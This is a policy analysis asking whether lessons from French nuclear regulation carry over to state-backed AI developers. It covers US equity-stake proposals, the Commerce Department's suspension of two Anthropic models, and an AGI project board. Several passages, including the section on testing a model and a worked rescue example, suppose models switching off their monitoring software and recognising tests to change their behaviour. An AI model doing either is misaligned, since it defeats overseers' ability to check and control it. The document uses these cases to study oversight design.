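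Sanders's bill would put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund under a seven-member commission, with voting rights and seats on the companies' boards. The government could use those votes and seats to influence the companies' decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly proposed that every leading American developer give 5% of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware values OpenAI's 5% at $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round, and adds that a deal might need an act of Congress.

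Altman later told an interviewer that the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had suggested a "digital dividend", paid to Americans from taxes on the AI sector, and its policy proposals also mentioned sovereign wealth funds. Microsoft and Meta showed little enthusiasm for government stakes. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said he had not discussed such stakes with the White House.

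Some critics doubted that the public would gain much. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Fortune (2026) called a government stake in companies with such losses a bailout. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he expected no normal dividends for a very long time. If both are right, the government would start out more like Areva's shareholder than EDF's, with an investment that might need more public money.

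Another objection concerns safety. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government an interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If a stop order reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% holder would lose almost $4.3 billion on paper, more than ten times the largest estimate of EDF's lost sales at Tricastin. With the 50% stake in Sanders's bill, the loss would be about $43 billion.

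Altman's idea of equal contributions would change the conflict of interest. If a government fund owned 5% of every leading developer and the government stopped one company's model, some customers would move to the others, and the fund would recover part of its loss. But a safety rule that slowed all the developers would lower the value of the whole fund. The government might therefore be fairly willing to act against one company but much less willing to adopt strict general rules.

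Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the shares to fund investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. They had not decided by mid-June, and the Congressional Research Service found that the administration had released no details by July. No deal appears to have followed by early December.

The United States also has no equivalent of the French agency that manages state shareholdings. When the government bought into companies during the 2008 financial crisis, a special inspector general reported to Congress every quarter, and a congressional panel and the federal audit office also watched the programme. The government's present holdings, which Fortune (2026) puts at $27 billion, have no such supervision. A dedicated agency would make clear which officials speak for the shareholder, though France shows that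 it would not remove the ownership conflict.

### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

Trump postponed the first version of an order on advanced AI, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 2 June he signed a slimmer one, Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

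The order deals only with the danger of AI being used for cyberattacks. Officials are to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order's terms, nothing in this section of the order authorises a mandatory licence.

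Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company decided it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said a demonstration it reviewed showed only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe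 models, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, writing in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press that appropriate safeguards were in place for them. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That term is too vague for another developer to know what it must do.

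OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. On the day Lutnick eased the ban on Mythos, it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a wider release on 8 July. Altman then said government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

Adam Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system because, he argues, the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Participation is formally voluntary, but every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner set out the licensing argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and returned to it in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication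 Lawfare.

Conner works for a think tank that opposes the administration on most issues, and two cases in one month do not yet amount to a system. Still, the GPT-5.6 release supports him, because the company held back a finished product at officials' request and waited for their approval.

The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October Conner was still asking which models it covered, who could see it and whether developers could share models with foreign governments. Keeping the framework secret may protect details of cyber tests, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat developers alike.

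The legal basis for the withdrawal is also weak. According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Harvard Law Review considers the export rules a strained fit. The government could have added the models to its control list instead, but Trump's officials had rescinded the Biden-era rule that created the category covering them. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the June order for relying on executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The order also states that it creates no legally enforceable rights.

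The withdrawal resembles a stop order, but ASN told EDF what it had to inspect or repair, and EDF could work towards a restart. The letter of 12 June gave Anthropic no comparable condition. The case also does not show that the US government would stop a company whose losses it shared, because it owned no part of Anthropic and was already fighting the company over the supply chain designation. Just Security notes speculation that this dispute was why Commerce singled out Anthropic.

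The ban did some harm to the government's own policy of promoting American AI exports. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that foreign customers would hesitate to buy a product that Washington might switch off. This risk to exports gives the government a reason to avoid such bans even without a stake in the developer.

### The Commerce Department's many jobs

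The US Commerce Department promotes AI while also testing and restricting models. It helps companies in the export programme with faster export licences, priority for federal credit and diplomatic support. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has negotiated several of the government's corporate stakes. The department also tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and enforces the export controls.

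About a week after Lutnick banned foreigners from using Anthropic's models, he was leading talks at the G7 summit about giving other countries more access to advanced AI, according to Axios. One person can sincerely hold both positions, but no separate official was responsible for putting safety first.

The June order gives the main role in testing to the Treasury, the Department of Defense (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security, while Commerce is only one of the bodies they consult. Semafor reported that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop its similar work while they implemented the order. The centre's parent agency had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements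 did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

The NSA has the technical knowledge to test models for hacking ability, but it is also likely to use that ability itself. On 5 June Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA therefore helps decide how dangerous a model is while its own government wants the model for intelligence and military work. This conflict of interest is more like the one at France's military nuclear sites than the one at EDF, because it comes from government use and secrecy rather than dividends.

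None of these bodies is legally independent of the President. A tester who disagreed with a release could advise against it but could not issue an order binding on the President's other appointees.

### An early forecast of gradual control

*Soft Nationalization* (2024), by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the US government would take control of advanced AI gradually. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast something closer to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Cheng and Katzke thought the government was unlikely to merge the developers into one project, for legal, political and practical reasons. They argued that private investors had too much at stake and that the industry was too large and too connected to the rest of the economy.

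They expected officials to choose from many policy tools and to use more of them as national security worries grew. Full ownership would be a last resort. Because each step might look like ordinary regulation, it would become hard to tell regulating a company from nationalising it.

Two years later, this description fits the United States better than the Manhattan Project analogy does. Officials restricted models on national security grounds without buying a share or taking over a laboratory. They used an existing law in a new way, and a second developer then accepted limits at their request.

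Other events fit the forecast less well. The government imposed its strongest control abruptly and lifted it within three weeks, whereas the forecast describes control that mostly accumulates. OpenAI, not a security agency, proposed the equity stake, and the public argument for it was about sharing wealth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions other possible motives, such as winning Trump's friendship or securing government contracts. A company may also welcome partial nationalisation if it expects the government to regulate it more gently as a shareholder.

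Soft nationalization also does not necessarily increase safety. A government can control who uses a model, and for what, without checking whether the model is safe. The June order covers hacking ability but not, for example, the risk that a model escapes human control.

### The United Kingdom

Britain also puts investment and testing in one ministry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promotes the AI industry and is responsible for the sovereign AI programme. The AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, is part of the same department. The government founded the institute in 2023 and renamed it in 2025.

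The institute tests models by agreement with their developers. It is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. Anthropic lists it among the testers who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before launch. Such access gives the government expert knowledge, but the institute has to keep developers willing to cooperate. IRSN did not have to do this with EDF when it examined the company's reactors for ASN.

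The ownership conflict is small for now. The £500 million fund (about $675 million) is less than a sixtieth of the value of a 5% stake in OpenAI, and it aims to support start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI. The British state has no stake in the companies that make most of the advanced models the institute tests. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. The conflict would grow if the fund backed a developer that became important enough for the institute to test.

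Britain depends more on the American government than on its own investments. The June directive barred all foreign nationals, including cyber defenders from partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains. On its face, that also shut out the institute's British staff, and an outside tester is of little use if another government can withdraw its access overnight.

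Britain's data protection regulator and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, are legally independent. Either could act against an AI service that broke the law in its field, but neither has a general power to stop a developer from releasing a model because it might be dangerous.

### France and the European Commission

The French state and the Caisse des Dépôts, a public institution, own Bpifrance, which has invested in Mistral since the company's first funding round in 2023. Bpifrance took part again in 2025, when the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a round of €1.7 billion. The state is also a customer through the armed forces ministry's framework agreement with Mistral. But Mistral is not yet a state-owned champion, because the state owns only a small minority of the company and private investors can fund it without public help.

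In January 2025 the government created the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) to evaluate AI. INESIA brings together four existing public bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a team of experts on digital platforms. It has no legal personality. The Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security runs it jointly with the economy ministry's department for business.

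France gave its AI evaluators none of the protections it gave ASN. INESIA has no college of commissioners with fixed terms, and it cannot issue a stop order. The economy ministry, which promotes French technology companies, also helps steer AI evaluation. This arrangement is reasonable for assembling experts quickly, but it would be poorly suited to deciding whether Mistral could release a dangerous model.

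France's data protection regulator, CNIL, is an independent authority with some power over AI developers. It has the same legal status that ASN had and can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully. Its Italian counterpart used a similar power in March 2023, when it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes the regulator had specified. This was a stop order from an independent body, but it concerned privacy and age checks, and the Italian state owned no shares in OpenAI that could lose value.

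The European Commission supervises compliance with the most important safety rules from outside the national governments. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

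The French government cannot overrule a Commission decision under the AI Act. The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, and the Commission owns no shares in Mistral. The Act gives the Commission a power over AI safety that it does not have over the safety of French reactors.

But the Commission also wants European AI companies to succeed. In 2025 it announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. This gives it a conflict of interest as a promoter of the companies it regulates, although it does not own them. Governments nominate the commissioners, and the AI Office is part of the Commission rather than a separate authority. The Act also exempts models used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not cover a secret government project.

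Governments can try to weaken the rules before the Commission applies them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Bpifrance had already invested in Mistral, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was advising the company. That investment cannot explain the whole position, because Germany and Italy also held it and France had wider hopes for its technology industry. The final Act kept binding duties, which a purely French law might not have done.

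### China

China's national and local governments invest in AI on a larger scale. Officials set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025, and older state funds finance chips and start-ups. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI firms that had received both public and private venture capital. The government had invested first in 71% of them, which may have signalled to private investors that a firm was worth backing. These investments often give the state a say in the firm's decisions.

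The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's lead regulator of AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials question models before accepting a registration, and they can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. Much of the assessment concerns political content. The rules do not apply to research or to systems used only within a company, so a laboratory can build a powerful model without this approval if it does not offer the model to the public.

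The CAC has real power over developers but is not independent of the country's leadership, because it is also the office of a Communist Party commission. It even has an indirect shareholder's interest in a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the developer of the Doubao chatbot. In 2021, a state company partly owned by a fund that the CAC helped to establish bought 1% of the subsidiary and could appoint one of its three directors.

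A 1% stake puts little public money at risk, so it gives the state only a weak financial reason to be lenient. The board seat matters more, because it lets the state supervise the company from the inside. State laboratories and large public funds create a stronger conflict, since the same political leadership pays for the models, wants them to compete with American ones and controls the regulator.

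| Country | Who owns or funds developers | Who tests models | Who can stop a release | Is any of them legally independent of the government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Private investors; the government is a customer and has discussed equity stakes | The NSA under the June order; the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department, through export controls of doubtful legality | No |
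| United Kingdom | Mostly private investors; a £500 million public fund supports start-ups | The AI Security Institute, by agreement with developers | Nobody on general safety grounds; the data protection regulator and Ofcom within their own fields | Those two regulators are; the institute is not |
| France | Mostly private investors; Bpifrance has a small stake in Mistral | INESIA; the European Commission can also evaluate models | The European Commission; CNIL where personal data is involved | CNIL and the Commission are; INESIA is not |
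| China | Private companies, state funds and state-backed laboratories | Developers themselves, with checks by the CAC | The CAC, for services offered to the public | No |

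## Which lessons carry over from French nuclear regulation to AI

None of these four countries has an independent authority of its own that can stop an AI developer on general safety grounds. The argument for creating one on the French model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. France's nuclear safety regulator constrained a state-owned champion.
2. Identifiable institutions made that possible, above all the regulator's sole power over shutdowns and start-ups, its protected commissioners and its published expert advice.
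3. A national AI project, meaning advanced AI development that a government owns, largely funds or directs, resembles EDF in the respects that matter.
4. Comparable institutions could therefore constrain a national AI project.

### What the French record establishes

The main problem with premise 1 is that ASN was strict mostly when France could bear the consequences, and that it approved the Flamanville vessel while Areva's rescue depended on a favourable finding. Still, it refused EDF's cheaper options for the Tricastin embankment and the Flamanville welds. The evidence therefore supports a narrower premise, that ASN could impose losses of up to about €1.5 billion on a state-owned firm when the country had other electricity to use. Nobody knows whether it could have imposed losses ten times as large, and a government with a large stake in a leading AI developer might face a loss of that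 size.

Premise 2 may be wrong to attribute French regulators' willingness to stand up to EDF to their institutions rather than to the people involved. The regulators still worked inside the ministries when they made EDF replace its reactors' vessel heads in the 1990s, and ASN's first chairman had run the old ministerial directorate. Perhaps a group of confident engineers would have stood up to EDF under any statute.

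The vessel heads case shows that a regulator can be strict without formal independence, but not what happens when ministers want the opposite of what it decides. In the winter of 2016–2017, ministers had good reason to want the reactors back on the grid but no legal way to overrule ASN. The contrast between the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors and the American nuclear weapons plants also supports premise 2, because only the reactors need an outside regulator's permission to run. The evidence is strongest for the power to withhold permission. It is weaker for fixed terms and published advice because ASN had all these protections at once, so nobody can separate their effects.

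### Testing a reactor and testing a model

The conflict of interest created by state ownership carries over easily to AI, because it comes from the state's finances, not the technology. It is less clear that a regulator could judge an AI model as well as ASN judged a reactor.

ASN accepted the Flamanville vessel after a calculation gave a reserve factor above 1. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a similar American rule, under which a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task.) By contrast, Hastings-Woodhouse found that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly leave the risk thresholds vague and do not specify which tests would detect a breach.

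Even a precise threshold would be hard to check. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 trials to see whether a model will switch off the software that monitors it, and the model never does. By a common statistical rule, the highest plausible failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials, or 1% here. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, the test result would be compatible with up to 10,000 failures a day. With 30,000 trials and no failures, that limit would fall to 100 a day.

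More trials help only if the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on advanced AI for an international panel, with contributions from more than 100 experts. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, it found that some models, unlike steel, can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit.

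Specialists who see the same evidence can also disagree about it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a fuller private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

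All this weakens the precedent, because an authority that refused a model would often have no figure like the reserve factor to defend its decision. It also strengthens the case for independence, because it matters more whether the person judging stands to lose money when the evidence leaves more room for judgement. Nuclear safety is itself less exact than it looks. The vessel's reserve factor depended on the choice of safety factor and on tests of other domes, and ASN had no calculation showing that the Tricastin embankment justified closing four reactors.

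### Stopping a model

A regulator can deal with the danger from a reactor by closing it, because the reactor stays where it is. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. If the developer runs the model only on its own computers, a stop order works faster than it would at a nuclear plant, as Anthropic showed when it disabled two models in June. But if the developer has published the weights, or someone has stolen them, an order to the developer won't stop other people from using their copies.

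Timing is a bigger difference. ASN dealt with the Flamanville vessel too late, but the delay cost money without endangering anyone, because a half-built reactor contains no fuel and cannot melt down. An AI model can be dangerous before its release. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions theft of a model used internally, misuse by the developer's staff, and loss of human control over a model during training. An authority with power only over public release, roughly like ASN's power over start-up, would miss these dangers.

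Nuclear reviews are also slow. ASN received the first test results on the vessel's steel at the end of 2014 and reached its conclusion in June 2017, about two and a half years later. An AI model is usually out of date in much less time. Even with unusually good access, METR published its review of Anthropic's July models 16 weeks later, on 5 November.

The owner of a product with a short commercial life loses proportionally much more from a delay. The Tricastin reactors stood idle for about 68 days, less than half a percent of a 40-year life. If an AI model sold for a hypothetical eight months before a better one replaced it, the same 68 days would be more than a quarter of its commercial life. A government that owns the developer will therefore press harder for a quick answer than the French state needed to. That is a reason to protect the evaluator from the government and to give it enough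 staff to answer quickly.

France could close four reactors because it had more than 50 others. A flaw in an AI model affects every copy, much as a design flaw affects all EDF's reactors of one type, so an order to withdraw the model affects all its users on the same day. But a developer can go on selling its previous model at little extra cost, whereas few countries can afford to keep spare reactors idle. Unless the old model has the same flaw, customers keep the service at somewhat lower quality. An AI regulator could therefore find it easier than ASN to order a shutdown, provided that hospitals and ministries do not depend on abilities that only the newest model has.

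### Secrecy, rivalry and expertise

ASN's authority did not cover military sites, where an official who serves the ministers oversees safety. If a national AI project were mainly a weapons programme, that arrangement would be the closest French precedent, and it offers little support for premise 4.

International rivalry adds a pressure that ASN never faced over a shutdown. No other country gained a military advantage while Tricastin was idle. A government that believes it is racing to develop advanced AI may see every month of testing as helping its rival, and it may be wrong about the race. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. An independent authority could not judge how far ahead a rival is, but it could at least keep that question out of the safety finding.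 Ministers would then have to say openly that they were accepting a known danger for the sake of speed.

AI also has a shortage of people qualified to regulate it. ASN and its expert institute together had almost 2,300 staff shortly before they merged. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting AI overseers from the US government's testing centre and from a few small organisations, such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, and warns that a good publication record in AI is not enough. The proposal cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A national project that hired most of the leading developers' employees would make the shortage worse, because few experienced people would remain outside it.

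Premise 3 is therefore right about the conflict over money but only partly right about testing and stopping. It is mostly wrong for a secret military project.

### Whether a government could build the same institutions

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the country backing the developer can create a regulator like ASN. American law now makes this difficult.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can no longer protect the members of any commission that wields executive power from such dismissal. The Court said an agency exercises such power when it carries out a mandate from Congress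 against private parties. An AI commission that could order a company to withhold a model would surely fit that description. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the affected bodies. On the same day the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI regulator could not claim.

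Congress can also refuse to confirm the President's nominees, require a minimum number of members for any decision, or require more than a simple majority. Either requirement makes it harder to release a model if the developer needs the commission's approval, but harder to stop a dangerous one if the developer may release it unless the commission objects.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants, is an example of the second arrangement. In January 2025 the five-seat board fell to two members and lost its quorum for the second time in two years, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. By late October it had one member, Nuclear News reported in *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, reported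 that after a year without a quorum the board could offer only non-binding advice. The plants did not need the board's permission to operate, so they could keep running while it lacked a quorum.

### A board for a government AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a more extreme case than EDF, in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The proposal takes no position on whether this would be wise. It announces four priorities but sets out only three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control AI that is more intelligent than people. It should stay able to abandon the race if the evidence suggests that nobody can win it safely. And it should plan from the start for the world after AGI. Seven safety features are to support these aims:

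- Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model rises by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a dangerous ability from an agreed list. Staff who disagree with a decision can take it to a review panel.
- Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run at once. A longer pause needs more senior approval.
- A board of civilian experts, with legal powers from Congress, approves or forbids the main steps.
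- Auditors check whether the project follows its own safety rules, and a separate team estimates the chance of a catastrophe at each stage.
- A separate office tracks rival countries' progress and plans for crises. Keeping it apart from the developers gives it less reason to exaggerate the threat.
- A national laboratory works on ways to verify that countries are obeying any future agreement to limit AI.
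- The board approves a plan for using AI to do AI research, with limits on its authority and on how much it may speed up the work.

The board is the closest equivalent to ASN. The technical team would have to bring it a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. It would do this at four points: before the main training run, after it, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. A supermajority would have to agree each time. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model, and concludes that pauses are likely.

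On paper, this board would be stronger than ASN in one respect, because it could refuse before the project had spent money on training. It would also be much stronger than the weapons board, whose recommendations the energy secretary may reject. But it would not be very independent of the government, because the President would be in charge of the project and would also nominate the board's members, subject to Senate approval. After *Slaughter*, the President might also be able to dismiss them, although the Court did not settle whether this applies to a board with power over a government project and none over private parties.

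The proposal also counts the board among the project's leaders, alongside executive branch officials, whereas ASN's commissioners had no part in running EDF. People who share responsibility for a project's success may find it hard to halt it, however good their technical judgement. The government would be regulating itself, though with a strong internal check. GAO works for Congress, so it could review the project from outside, but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that it has the technical skill to examine the safety of advanced AI.

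### Private companies or public laboratories

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes avoiding a government project altogether. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world could buy their shares, and the host government would regulate them. That government could still block an unsafe product, or halt the development of more advanced models until a company met certain standards, but it would give up the option of nationalising the company.

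Part of Bostrom's case is about fairness, since an American government project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares this with share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans shared the project equally and nobody else had any part of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal.

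His other reasons relate more directly to safety. Rival countries that can invest in a project have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Property law is old and familiar, whereas a new international body would take years to set up. A company and a government can also check each other, while a secret state project might be overseen by very few people. For example, Harry Truman, then Vice President, did not know about the Manhattan Project until President Roosevelt died.

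This model is attractive for a safety regulator because the government need own little or none of the firm. But Bostrom allows the host government to favour a single company with subsidies and tax breaks and to hold back its competitors. Such a company would be a national champion whoever owned it, and ministers would not want its product to fail. He also wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will resist any attempt to confiscate the company. They would also lose money if a regulator issued a stop order. The conflict of interest from ownership would move from the treasury to the savings of the people who make and influence policy, where it might be harder to see.

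Bostrom also expects ordinary rule-making to be too slow if AI advances very quickly. He suggests placing government representatives inside the company, or creating a board to watch it continuously. Such close monitoring might have helped ASN, which heard about the bad welds at Flamanville more than a year after the builders noticed them. But inspectors who spend every day with a company's staff are easier to capture. In a later version of the paper, Bostrom discusses a "golden share", which can give a government a veto without a large financial stake. It would reduce the ownership conflict, but ministers would hold the veto rather than an independent body.

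The security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make the opposite case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). If investors abandoned the two companies, they would turn the companies' research into national laboratories and run their computing like a public water or power supply. A public owner could make the models open to scrutiny and would not have to please advertisers. It could also stop several companies from spending huge sums to train very similar models.

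*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay on the same question, adds that fewer developers would mean fewer chances for a reckless release or a malicious user, and that governments tend to be more patient than companies. It also warns of the dangers of concentrating so much power and of a more hostile race between countries. Another advantage, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, is that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without the worry that a less careful competitor would overtake it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) prefers a partnership of allied countries, partly because having several decision-makers would probably make it safer and harder to misuse. Such a partnership would be less secure against theft than a national project, but more secure than a company.

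Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress for oversight and propose no separate safety regulator. France began similarly in 1945, when the state's atomic research body checked its own installations, and took 61 years to create ASN. Their plan would also start with the rescue of a failing company, when the government has the most to gain financially from a favourable safety finding.

AI developers need an independent regulator whether they are publicly or privately owned. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of a company the state partly owns. Private ownership reduces this problem. But the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible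 for an industry's performance is always under some pressure to protect that industry. Kahn was writing about utilities in general, and his argument did not involve state ownership.

### A rescue that depends on a safety test

Suppose a government owns 60% of an AI developer that will run out of cash on 30 September. It promises €3 billion of new capital if the company's next model passes a safety evaluation before then. With the money and the model the company would be worth €10 billion, and without them nothing. If the model passes, the state has paid €3 billion for a holding worth €6 billion. If the model fails, the state keeps its €3 billion but its shares are worthless. A pass therefore leaves the state €3 billion better off. (All these figures are invented, but France was in a similar position with Areva in 2017.)

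Under the rules, the model may switch off its monitoring software in no more than 1% of trials. In August the evaluators run 300 trials, and the model switches it off in two of them, a rate of 0.7%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%. In many of the other trials, the model wrote that it was probably taking a test. A larger set of trials would give a better estimate, but not until November.

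| Step | Evaluator inside the investing ministry | Independent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluators? | The minister who promised the rescue | The President and parliament, for fixed terms |
| Who holds the evidence? | The developer, which sends its results to the ministry | The authority, which runs its own trials and keeps the records |
| Who publishes the findings? | The minister, who chooses what to release and when | The authority, before it makes its decision |
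| Who can stop the release? | The minister, after hearing the evaluators' advice | The authority, without the minister's consent |
| What happens to the rescue? | The minister can accept 0.7% as a pass and pay | A refusal or a request for more trials blocks the payment |

The model can pass without anyone in the ministry lying. The measured rate is below the limit, and an official who wants more trials will hear from colleagues there that the company cannot survive until November. The minister approves the model and promises more testing after its release. The public learns that it passed, but only the evaluators and the developer know about the 2% or the trials in which the model recognised the test.

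The independent authority has already published both facts. Its commissioners can ask for the larger set of trials, and nobody can dismiss them for it. But they too know that the company will fail in September if they wait, and that thousands of people will blame them. They might settle for a compromise, such as letting the company release the model to a few hundred customers while the trials continue. That could be sensible or a way to avoid refusing, and outsiders would find it as hard to tell which as they did with the Flamanville vessel.

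Independence changes who decides and what the public can find out, but the deadline puts the same pressure on the commissioners as on the minister. Only the government can remove the deadline, by lending the company enough money to last until the trials are complete, whatever their results. The French state's €3.3 billion loan gave Areva some of the time it needed. After such a loan, the regulator could ask for more evidence without destroying the company, although a final refusal would still destroy it.

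### Design rules

The example and the French record suggest eight rules for a government that backs an AI developer. All of them have a price.

1. A developer needs the authority's consent to release a model, and silence does not count as consent. ASN had this power over start-ups, which is why EDF had to repair the Flamanville welds first. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite for the United States: a compulsory federal evaluation that cannot block a release, by a body that reports to a cabinet-level official. If the evaluation is late, the developer may go ahead. OpenAI's rule protects companies from a slow regulator. Under the French rule, an understaffed authority would hold up safe models, and a president could paralyse a developer by leaving the authority's seats empty.

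2. The authority's first decision comes before training, and another comes before the developer uses the model internally. EDF installed the Flamanville vessel almost a year before ASN saw the first test results, and by then a refusal had become extremely expensive. Early decisions mean that the authority must also examine models that never reach the public, while researchers wait.

3. The authority runs its own tests. ASN had Areva repeat old factory tests under outside supervision once it knew that the forge's records were unreliable. This needs expensive computing and scarce staff. If the authority keeps its own copy of the weights, thieves also have a second place to look, so it may be better to send inspectors to the developer's premises.

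4. The authority publishes its experts' findings before it decides, and the developer does not choose what to leave out. France had early publication when IRSN was separate, and made it less secure with the merger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why control over the text matters. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that this had happened, but readers could not check its reasoning. Wider publication would give competitors, and perhaps attackers, some useful information.

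5. Public money never depends on a pass. The Areva rescue shows how such a condition casts doubt even on a decision that may have been technically sound. Without the condition, taxpayers may end up supporting a company whose model never becomes fit to sell. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would rule out any automatic rescue for this reason. A loan with a fixed end date is a compromise between the two.

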